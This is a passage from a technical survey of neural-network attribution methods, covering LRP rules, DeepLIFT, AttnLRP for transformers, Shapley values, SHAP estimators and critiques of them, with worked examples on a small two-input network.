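The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight wij by wij + γ max(wij, 0) in both the numerator and the denominator, so when the inputs are positive, every positive contribution grows by a factor of 1 + γ. With γ = 1, the contribution of x2 to h2 rises from 2 to 4 while the contribution of x1 stays at −1, so the unit of relevance in h2 splits into −1/3 for x1 and 4/3 for x2. As γ grows, these shares approach 0 and 1. The split at the output doesn't change, because both nonzero contributions there are positive.

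The total relevance is the same for every value of γ, so the summing property gives no reason to prefer one value over another. People use the gamma rule because it reduces noise. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) saw a lot of noise in the maps of image transformers but none in those of language models, so they used gamma only for images. They removed parts of each image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. On one image transformer, an earlier version of LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while their own method, also with gamma, scored 6.19, so most of the improvement for that model came from the gamma rule, which has to be tuned.

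### DeepLIFT

Neither rule recovers the contribution of h1, because both divide up the values on a single input, and h1 is zero there. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, divides up changes. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, which plays the part of the baseline, and records how far every neuron moved between the two. The difference is written Δ. If C(xi) is the contribution of xi to the change in an output t, the scores must satisfy

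Σi C(xi) = Δt

A bias has the same value in both runs, so it cancels and cannot hold any of the total.

DeepLIFT tracks contributions using multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that caused it, m = C(x) / Δx, so it resembles a derivative taken over a finite step. Two rules give the multipliers for most networks. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function, it is the change in the output divided by the change in the input, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule. If the input has barely changed, they use the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number near zero.

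Multipliers for successive layers combine in the same way as derivatives:

m(xi → t) = Σj m(xi → yj) × m(yj → t)

This chain rule preserves the total. Multiplying both sides by Δxi and summing over all the inputs gives, for each hidden neuron yj, the products Δxi × m(xi → yj). These are the scores for that layer, so they add up to Δyj. This leaves Σj Δyj × m(yj → t), which equals Δt for the same reason. The chain rule also lets a programmer implement the method as ordinary backpropagation with each activation function's derivative replaced by its average slope between the reference and the input, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out.

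For the example, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), the calculation looks like this:

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming sum at the reference | 1 | 0 |
| Incoming sum at the input | −2 | 1 |
| Change in the sum | −3 | 1 |
| Change in the activation | −1 | 1 |
| Multiplier of the ReLU | 1/3 | 1 |
| Multiplier from the neuron to f | −1 | 1 |
| Contribution passed to x1 | 1/3 | −1 |
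| Contribution passed to x2 | 2/3 | 2 |

The input x1 moved by 1 and enters h1 with a weight of −1, the ReLU has a multiplier of 1/3, and h1 enters f with a weight of −1, so x1's contribution through h1 is 1 × (−1) × 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. The input x2 moved twice as far with the same weight, so its contribution through h1 is 2/3. These sum to 1, the amount h1 added to f by switching off. Adding the contributions through h2 gives totals of −2/3 for x1 and 8/3 for x2, which sum to 2.

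Integrated gradients gave the same scores. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the sum inside each hidden neuron changes at a steady rate, so the average derivative of its ReLU over the line equals the average slope in the Rescale rule. In a network with more layers, the sums in the later layers no longer change at a steady rate, and the two methods can give different scores. DeepLIFT takes much less computation, since it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

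DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in its scores. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. Just below x = 10, both scores are zero. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.01 at x = 10.01, which equals the change in output from the reference.

The method also has the problem of choosing a reference. For images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used all zeros, the background colour. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over the copies. For the minimum of two inputs, with a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. A variant called RevealCancel addresses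 this by treating positive and negative changes separately.

### Adapting the rules to transformers

Transformers contain operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs. Most of them multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another. The usual solution is to freeze one of the two quantities at its value for the given input. The rest of the operation is then linear, and relevance passes through it without loss.

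Normalisation layers need a special rule for passing relevance backward. They subtract the average from a vector and divide by its standard deviation, or in some models just divide by its typical size. Doubling every entry hardly changes the result, so gradient times input gives scores that add up to roughly zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears into the constant term. In a 2022 paper, Ali and colleagues therefore treated the number that the layer divides by as a constant.

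Activation functions need similar treatment. The GELU, which many language models use, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = −1 the gate is about 0.159, so the output is −0.159. The derivative there is −0.083, because the gate closes further as x falls, so gradient times input gives +0.083, which has the wrong sign. Freezing the gate at 0.159 and multiplying by x gives the correct amount, −0.159. Ordinary LRP does the same thing when it passes all the relevance through an activation function. For a ReLU, unlike a GELU, this gives the same result as gradient times input.

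An attention head takes a weighted sum of vectors called values. It computes the weights, or attention pattern, by comparing two other sets of vectors, the queries and keys, and applying the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Ali and colleagues froze the attention pattern too, so all the relevance goes to the values. The drawback is that the scores leave out why the head gave one token more weight than another.

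Achtibat and colleagues wanted to explain the attention pattern as well, so their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. Gradient times input would count the product twice. If y = ab, the derivative with respect to a is b, and the derivative with respect to b is a, so each factor gets ab. With a = 3 and b = 4, each gets 12, for a total of 24, although the output is only 12. Halving both gradients gives each factor 6, and the two shares sum to the output. By the same reasoning, each factor in a product of N factors gets 1/N of the output.

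AttnLRP then passes the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax using gradient times input, which loses some relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is acceptable because a softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. For one question about Mount Everest, two earlier methods that kept the total exact at this step produced scores as large as 10^15, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) had found that applying the usual rules to both sides of a matrix product breaks the summing property, and restored the total by rescaling the scores afterwards.

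*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines these rules to estimate the effect of replacing hidden activations. It freezes the normalisation factor, the gate of the activation function and the attention pattern. It halves the gradients only where an MLP layer multiplies two vectors entry by entry, as Llama's does. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which deals with models that take both images and text, stays closer to AttnLRP by dividing relevance between attention weights and values.

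Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that these rules can be implemented by changing a few operations in the forward pass and running ordinary backpropagation, without special backward code for every layer. To halve the gradients of a product, for instance, the programmer writes it as ½ab + ½ab and marks the second half as a constant, which leaves the output unchanged. The result is a replacement model, a copy of the network that matches it on one input but has frozen factors where the original has nonlinearities. Gradient times activation in this copy gives the relevance of any neuron in any layer. On BERT, an older language model, this version of AttnLRP ran nearly twice as fast as the original software.

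It is still unclear whether to freeze the attention pattern or share relevance with it, and experiments have given conflicting results. Achtibat and colleagues tested next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, replacing tokens in order of relevance as they had done with image patches. AttnLRP scored 10.93, frozen attention 7.85, integrated gradients with 20 points 4.05, and gradient times input 0.18. With smaller models, Liu and colleagues often found the opposite order for integrated gradients and gradient times input.

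Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 sentences in which a noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between the subject and its verb, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, it was in 88% of cases with AttnLRP, 69% with frozen attention and 24% with random scores. In the small version of GPT-2, frozen attention did slightly better than AttnLRP, at 74% compared with 71%. They could not explain the difference between model families. The test assumes that the model relies on the subject, so an accurate map would fail if the model used some other clue.

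*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance scores with the effect of removing one token at a time from film reviews classified by BERT. On single sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on full-length reviews it was 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers. The paper attributes the disagreement to the softmax step, where the derivative poorly predicts the effect of removing one input when the inputs are large but similar.

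### One function, two sets of scores

The most serious objection to these rules is that their scores can depend on how a function is written. You et al. illustrate this with the product of three numbers, x1 = 2, x2 = 3 and x3 = 4, which is 24. A network can compute it as (x1 × x2) × x3 or as x1 × (x2 × x3), and the result is the same for any inputs.

In the first version, the rule splits the 24 units between (x1 × x2) and x3, which get 12 each. It then splits the first 12 between x1 and x2, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). In the second version, x1 gets 12 at the first split, and x2 and x3 share the rest, which gives (12, 6, 6). One set of scores makes x3 the most important input and the other makes it x1. Both add up to 24. (You and colleagues call this the epsilon rule for products, but ε plays no part in the arithmetic; the equal split alone causes the difference.)

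We can't choose between these answers by examining the function, because its value and gradients are the same in both versions, and setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes all 24. The scores therefore depend on the order of operations as well as the function, and a claim such as "x3 mattered twice as much as x1" is partly about where the brackets were placed. This violates implementation invariance, the axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues had already used to criticize LRP and DeepLIFT, and the example shows that the problem extends to the multiplications at the centre of attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes the dependence easy to see, because its software applies a rule to each operation recorded during the forward pass.

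The effect also appears with real images. You et al. built two attention networks without a softmax, with the same weights but multiplied queries, keys and values in a different order in each. Both recognised handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores from the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while those from integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

Defenders of the rules can reply that the softmax in a standard transformer comes between the two multiplications, so nobody can regroup them as in this experiment. You and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a direct test. The objection is also weaker when the aim is to score hidden neurons. Two networks that compute the same function with different neurons have no common list of neurons to score, so hidden scores have to depend on the implementation. The objection still applies to input scores, because x1,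 x2 and x3 are the same in both versions.

Another reply is that invariance does not guarantee useful scores. In the digit experiment, integrated gradients, the invariant method, had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing single pixels, and AttnLRP's correlation was close to zero in both networks. On the film reviews, integrated gradients had almost no correlation with the effect of removing single tokens, and both versions of LRP did better. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively in order of score, the two LRP methods separated important from unimportant tokens at least as well as the single-removal effects did. But these comparisons cover only one language model and two datasets.

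A more direct remedy is to rewrite the network in a standard form before applying the rules. For image networks, researchers do this by merging a type of normalisation layer into the convolution before it. You et al. note that this does not cover the products and softmax steps of a transformer. A plain product is easy to put in a standard form by treating all three factors as one operation. The 1/N rule then gives (8, 8, 8) however the factors are bracketed. Achtibat et al. derive that rule from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, which is calculated from only the function's outputs and so cannot depend on the order of the multiplications.

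## Shapley values for a network's inputs

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees are the players, any set of them is a coalition, and a payoff function v gives the profit of every coalition, including the empty one. Given these profits, the company has to decide how much of the full staff's profit to credit to each employee.

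Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in profit on arrival. These credits always add up to the full profit, but they depend on the order of arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that player's credits over every possible order. With n players, the formula is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, because the members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

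In the example network, the players are the inputs x1 and x2, whose actual values are 1 and 2. A coalition's payoff is the network's output when the inputs in the coalition have their actual values and the others have the baseline value 0. The payoff is 0 with no inputs, 1 with x1 alone, 3 with x2 alone and 2 with both.

| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
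| x2, then x1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Average | 0 | 2 |

### The axioms

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. Two are the summing property and linearity, which integrated gradients also has, with payoffs taking the place of network outputs. The other two are:

- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff gets zero.

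The proof writes the payoff function as a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which one particular group earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are null and get nothing, while the members are interchangeable and must share the 1 equally. This fixes the scores in every simple game, and linearity then determines the scores for the sum. The example breaks down into 1 if x1 is present, plus 3 if x2 is present, minus 2 if both are. Each input gets half of the −2, so x1 scores 1 − 1 = 0 and x2 scores 3 − 1 = 2.

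Without the summing property, other rules qualify, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) estimates both Banzhaf and Shapley values. If a door opens only when three people each turn a key, each person has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the scores sum to 3/4 rather than 1. The Shapley value gives each person 1/3.

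### The comparison with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gave (−2/3, 8/3) for the same network, input and baseline. Both methods' attributions sum to 2, as they would along any route from the baseline to the input, but integrated gradients follows the straight line, while the Shapley value averages the two routes that change one input at a time.

Both methods are linear, so we can split their scores into the part that comes through h1 and the part that comes through h2:

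| | Shapley: x1 | Shapley: x2 | Integrated gradients: x1 | Integrated gradients: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Through h2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | −2/3 | 8/3 |

Either input can switch h1 off by itself, so the Shapley value splits that effect equally between them. Integrated gradients splits it in proportion to the distance each input moved. In h2, x1 lowers the sum inside the neuron, which matters only if x2 has already raised that sum above zero. Adding x1 first therefore has no effect on h2, while adding it second has an effect of −1, so its Shapley score through h2 is the average, −0.5. Integrated gradients follows a straight line along which h2 stays on, so it gives x1 the full −1.

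The Shapley value uses only four outputs, one for each coalition, and no gradients, so it also works for models that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees, and for features that cannot vary continuously.

### From a model to a game

A model cannot run on a coalition, so someone has to decide what its output would be if some features were absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed using the expected output given the features that are present:

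v(S) = E[ f(z) | zS = xS ]

Here x is the input to explain, z is a random example from the data, and the condition requires z to match x on the features in S. The empty coalition's value is the model's average output. The Shapley values of this game are called SHAP values (short for Shapley additive explanations). Each is one feature's share of the difference between the model's output on x and its average output.

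Lundberg and Lee also noticed that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, explain a prediction with the same kind of formula, a constant plus one number for each feature present. They proved that, for such a formula, only the Shapley values have the summing property, give absent features a score of zero, and are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's score must not fall. They concluded that methods not based on Shapley values violate the summing property or consistency.

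The theorem holds for a given payoff function but does not determine which payoff function is right. Two people can compute exact Shapley values for the same model and input and get different results if they fill in the absent features differently.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Lundberg and Lee's definition draws the absent features from their conditional distribution, which is the distribution of their values given the values of the present features. That distribution is hard to estimate, so they suggested drawing the absent features independently of the present ones, for instance by copying them from randomly chosen training examples. Chen and colleagues call the results of these two methods conditional and marginal Shapley values, respectively. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of payoff as a central question in using SHAP, and refers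 to Sundararajan and Najmi's 2020 paper *The many Shapley values for model explanation*.

The difference shows up when features are correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 equals x1 90% of the time. The model f = x1 ignores x2. Its output is 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0.5 on average.

| Features present | Payoff, independent fill-in | Payoff, conditional fill-in |
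|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores (x1, x2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) |

With the conditional fill-in, x2 gets 40% of the credit even though the model never reads it, because knowing that x2 is 1 makes it likely that x1 is 1. This does not break the null player axiom, since x2 changes the payoff in that game.

If x2 always equals x1, the conditional scores for f are 0.25 each. A second model, g = x2, makes the same prediction as f on every real example and also gets 0.25 for each feature. With the independent fill-in, f gets (0.5, 0) and g gets (0, 0.5). So the independent scores show which inputs the model uses, and the conditional scores show which features carry information about its output. A bank checking whether its loan model uses a forbidden field needs the independent scores, while a regulator worried that postcode stands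 in for ethnicity may want the conditional ones.

The independent fill-in also has a weakness. When x2 always equals x1, it still runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Training did not constrain the model's behaviour on these inputs, but that behaviour affects the scores. Chen and colleagues add that the scores can be interpreted causally, but only as effects of changing the model's input numbers, not of changing the things in the world that those numbers represent.

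A single baseline is simpler than either distribution, but it can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. The versions make identical predictions, but one codes male as 0 and the other as 1. With a baseline of all zeros, being male scores 0 in the first version and −10 in the second. An average baseline removes the discrepancy, but it compares the person with someone half male and half female.

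Marginal Shapley values are the average of the Shapley scores from many single baselines. For the three baselines in the table of integrated gradients, (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), the Shapley scores of the example input are (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (−1/3, 1), compared with (−5/9, 11/9) for integrated gradients. Both pairs add up to 2/3.

### Sampling and Kernel SHAP

With n features there are 2^n coalitions, about a million for 20 features and over 10^18 for 60, so most software estimates the scores. One approach is to draw random orders of the features, add the features one at a time in each order, and record how much the payoff changes at each step. Each order requires n + 1 payoffs and gives one marginal contribution per feature. These contributions add up to the right total, so their averages over any number of orders do too.

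The individual scores are noisy, however, and making them ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many orders. Each payoff may be an average over many background examples. With 100 background images, a single order for a 28-by-28-pixel image takes 785 × 100 = 78,500 runs of the network.

Kernel SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, obtains all the scores from one regression. It represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, one for each feature, and fits the formula

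g = φ0 + φ1 z1 + … + φM zM

to the payoffs, where zi is 1 if feature i is present. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if a coalition of s features out of M has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and coalitions of two get 1/8. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match their payoffs exactly and so guarantees the summing property.

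In the example, the two coalitions with a single input have equal weight, so the regression minimises (1 − φ1)² + (3 − φ2)² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 2. The solution is φ1 = 0 and φ2 = 2. The fitted formula predicts 0 for x1 alone, where the payoff is 1, and 2 for x2 alone, where the payoff is 3. Both predictions are too low by 1 because a sum of separate effects cannot represent the interaction between the inputs.

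The older method LIME fits the same kind of formula, but with weights chosen by rule of thumb, and its coefficients are not Shapley values. Kernel SHAP gives exact results if it uses every coalition, which takes on the order of 2^M + M³ operations. In practice it uses a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer model runs than sampling each feature's contribution separately.

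Newer estimators extract more information from each run. Thies and colleagues fit an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled payoffs, because exact Shapley values are quick to compute for trees. These scores describe the trees, not the network. By linearity, the network's scores equal the trees' scores plus the scores of the difference between the network and the trees, which they estimate from the same samples. They find that this correction reliably improves the scores of single features but can worsen estimates of interactions among several features, because the noise grows quickly with the size of the group.

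### Exact values and guaranteed bounds

For a linear model with the independent fill-in, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For neural networks in general, computing SHAP values exactly is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as the number of ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and computer scientists regard these as harder than the NP problems of deciding whether a solution exists. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be easier.

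Boetius and colleagues exploit this with an algorithm called VeriSHAP. It uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification that passes a range of possible inputs through the layers and returns a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. Here the input range covers a whole group of coalitions at once, for example all those that include feature 3 and exclude feature 7. The algorithm works as follows:

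1. Put all the coalitions in one group and compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the payoffs in it.
2. Combine the groups' bounds, using the Shapley weights, into a lower and an upper bound for every feature's score.
3. Choose the groups that contribute most to the gap between the bounds, and split each by whether one further feature is present.
4. Set aside any group whose two bounds coincide, and repeat from step 2.

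In the example network, x1 contributes 1 to the empty coalition and −1 to the coalition containing only x2. With both coalitions in one group, even perfect bounds on x1's contribution would only narrow its score to between −1 and 1. After one split, each contribution is known exactly and has weight 1/2, so the score is 0. With more features, the method saves work whenever the network behaves linearly over a large group, because the bounds then coincide without further splitting.

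Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small tables of data, with 100 background examples and a limit of 600 seconds on one graphics card. These are median times over ten inputs for each network:

| Dataset | Features | Neurons in each hidden layer | All bounds within ±10% of the output | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 25 s |
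| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 s | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 s | not reached |

The standard software, which lists every coalition, was faster up to 20 features but ran out of memory at 22. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP found no tight bounds. The ±10% bounds for 60 features can single out a dominant feature but cannot rank the rest, because most of the 60 scores are likely to be much smaller than 10% of the output.

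VeriSHAP divided an image into 64 squares, treated each as one feature, and computed the exact Shapley values for a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. This took 34 seconds despite the 2^64 possible coalitions, because the payoff was constant over large groups of them. The baseline was all zeros, and the time may differ for other images or baselines.

The running time depended less on the network's width than on the number of features. On the mushroom data, it grew in proportion to the number of weights, up to a single hidden layer of 32,768 neurons. But nearly all of these networks classified the data perfectly and probably computed similar functions, so the test is weak evidence about large networks trained on harder tasks. None of these results approach the scale of a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons and a prompt of a hundred tokens.

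Exact values are also useful for checking the estimators. A single run of Kernel SHAP is much faster than VeriSHAP but doesn't show how large its error is. Repeating it 100 times to see the spread took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds. LeverageSHAP, a newer regression method, had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP. TreeMSR, an earlier estimator that also uses trees and a correction, was erratic on neural networks.

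### Do the axioms suit explanation?

Computing Shapley values exactly does not help if they are the wrong quantity. Boetius and colleagues say they do not aim to defend SHAP's axiomatic foundations, and they cite existing critiques, including a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues on problems with Shapley values as measures of feature importance.

The axioms make good sense for dividing money. A pound earned on one project is worth the same as a pound earned on another, so a worker's pay for two projects should be the sum of the pay for each, as linearity requires. In an explanation, adding two effects can hide both. In the example, x1 scores 1/2 through h1 and −1/2 through h2, for a total of 0, even though setting x1 to 0 would raise the output from 2 to 3. The null player axiom guarantees that an ignored input scores zero, but an input that affects the output can score zero too.

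One response is to report interactions as well. For two players, the Shapley interaction index is the payoff of both together, minus the payoffs of each alone, plus the payoff of neither. In the example, this is 2 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. A reader who sees scores of 0 and 2 together with an interaction of −2 knows that x1 matters. However, 60 features have 1,770 pairs to score, and the estimate for each pair is noisier than that for a single feature.

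### Irrelevant features with high scores

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) makes a stronger objection, based on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

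His simplest counterexample, which he credits to Olivier Létoffé, is a small decision tree with two yes/no features. If x1 is 1, the output is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is 1 − 6α when x2 is 0 and 1 + 2α when x2 is 1, where α can be any number except zero. The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x1 guarantees the output 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the payoffs are:

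| Features present | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − α |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 + α |
| Both | 1 |

Feature x1 adds α when it arrives first and subtracts α when it arrives second, so its score is 0. The same cancellation gave x1 a score of zero in the example network. The irrelevant feature x2 adds 2α when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second, so its score is α, which can be arbitrarily large. Marques-Silva and his co-workers have built similar cases for continuous and differentiable functions, so the jumps in a decision tree do not cause these scores.

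They also checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, each of which has 16 possible inputs. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score on at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, and in 1.90%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score.

The first of these figures is the largest but the least damaging. Suppose a function outputs 1 if any of its four features is 1, and the input is (0, 0, 0, 1). Only the last feature is relevant. Its SHAP value is about 0.23, while the others get about −0.06 each because learning that a feature is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. Those negative scores are correct under SHAP's definition, and the relevant feature still ranks first.

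The other figures count a function if the problem occurs on even one of its 16 inputs, which makes the problem look more common than it is. Irrelevant features outscored relevant ones in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or roughly one in ten. The rate may also be different for trained networks than for small logical functions with equally likely inputs.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the two sides define importance differently. In the decision tree, learning that x2 is 1 does raise the expected output, from 1 − α to 1 + α. SHAP divides the gap between the average output and the output for this input among the features, and learning x2 helps to close that gap. But few people who look at a SHAP chart think of the scores this way. If they take a high score to mean that changing the feature would change the prediction, they will be wrong about x2, whose value makes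 no difference as long as x1 is 1. The counterexamples therefore count against a common interpretation of the scores more than against the calculation.

### Corrected payoff functions

Marques-Silva also keeps the Shapley value. He blames the problem on using the expected output as the payoff, and proposes two replacements. The first is the probability that the prediction matches the one being explained. This removes the problem for outputs with more than two possible values, but it can still give irrelevant features high scores in yes/no functions. The second payoff is 1 if the coalition is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the decision tree, x1 alone is sufficient and x2 alone is not, so their scores are 1 and 0, which agrees with the logical definition. An irrelevant feature always scores zero with this payoff, because it never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient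 one.

With this correction, the scores no longer explain the size of the output. In the example network, neither input alone guarantees an output of exactly 2, so both are needed and each scores 1/2. These scores don't show that x2 raises the output and x1 can lower it. The correction suits classifiers, where many inputs share the same label, much better than networks with a numeric output, which almost any change to the input will alter.

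Proving that a coalition is sufficient is also impractical for a large model. Marques-Silva's prototype, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, and treats a coalition as sufficient if no example in the sample contradicts it. It then estimates the Shapley values by sampling coalitions, with a known bound on the sampling error. That bound doesn't account for coalitions that pass the check but may fail on an input outside the sample.

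Marques-Silva compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets, scoring the agreement between the tops of the two rankings from 0 to 1. The average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.05 on a dataset called coil2000 and 0 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. He concludes that the SHAP software's results are of very poor quality. However, he used his own payoff as the standard, so the comparison shows that the two definitions of importance often disagree in practice, but not which one serves the user better.

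## Propagating Shapley values through layers

Estimating Shapley values by sampling takes many runs of the network, while DeepLIFT scores every input with two forward passes and one backward pass. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed alongside Kernel SHAP, is meant to approximate Shapley values with roughly as much computation as DeepLIFT. Shapley values are hard to compute for a whole network, but most of its small components are simple enough to have a formula for them. Deep SHAP computes the scores for each component exactly and then chains them backward through the network.

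### Exact scores for small components

The formulas cover three kinds of component, including weighted sums and activation functions. In a weighted sum, the inputs do not interact, so each one adds the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added. Its Shapley value is therefore its weight times its change from the baseline. An activation function such as the ReLU has only one input, so that input's Shapley value is the whole change in the output.

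Max pooling, a layer common in image networks, outputs the largest of several neighbouring activations. Lundberg and Lee illustrate it with three men who answered five, four and zero questions correctly. The group earned one dollar for each correct answer by its best member, five dollars in total. Either of the first two men could have earned the first four dollars alone, so they split those equally. Only the first man could have earned the fifth, so the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. When Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, the answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the other methods' scores. Their algorithm for computing the Shapley values of a max function with M inputs takes on the order of M² steps, compared with M × 2^M for going through every coalition. For nine inputs, that is 81 compared with 4,608.

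Deep SHAP turns each of these scores into a multiplier by dividing it by the change that caused it, as DeepLIFT does. Suppose the output f depends on hidden values hj, which in turn depend on the inputs xi. If φ is a Shapley value within one component and E is an average over the data, the equations are:

m(hj → f) = φj(f, h) / (hj − E[hj])

m(xi → hj) = φi(hj, x) / (xi − E[xi])

m(xi → f) = Σj m(xi → hj) × m(hj → f)

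φi(f, x) ≈ m(xi → f) × (xi − E[xi])

The first two lines give the multipliers of the components, the third combines them using the chain rule, and the fourth converts the result back into a score. The average input serves as the baseline.

In a network with only weighted sums and one-input activations, these multipliers equal those of DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. With a baseline of (0, 0), Deep SHAP therefore gives the example network's inputs the scores (−2/3, 8/3), although the exact Shapley values are (0, 2).

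### Why the chain is only an approximation

Every component score in that calculation was exact, so the error must come from the chaining, as the neuron h1 shows. The sum inside h1 is 1 with neither input present, 0 with x1 alone, −1 with x2 alone and −2 with both. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the exact scores through h1 are (1/2, 1/2). The chain uses only the first and last of these ReLU outputs, which gives (1/3, 2/3).

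Replacing the ReLU in h1 with the straight line (s + 2)/3, where s is the incoming sum, leaves the component scores unchanged, because the line also gives 1 when s is 1 and 0 when s is −2. The chain therefore returns (1/3, 2/3) again. This is correct for the straight line, because x1 adds the same amount whether it is added first or second. For the ReLU, the correct answer is (1/2, 1/2). Since the two networks have identical component scores but different Shapley values, no formula that uses only the component scores can be right for both.

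Propagating Shapley values layer by layer leaves out how each ReLU behaves at the intermediate values it receives when only some of the inputs are present. The result is exact for a purely linear network. In other networks, errors can arise at every nonlinearity, and those from different neurons may add up or cancel.

### The RevealCancel rule

Through h2, the chain gives (−1, 2), while the exact scores are (−1/2, 3/2). In this neuron, x1 lowers the sum by 1 and x2 raises it by 2. The RevealCancel rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced as a variant of the Rescale rule, handles such opposing inputs. For each neuron, it puts the inputs that raise the sum in one group and those that lower it in another, then computes Shapley values with the two groups as players. It divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions to the sum.

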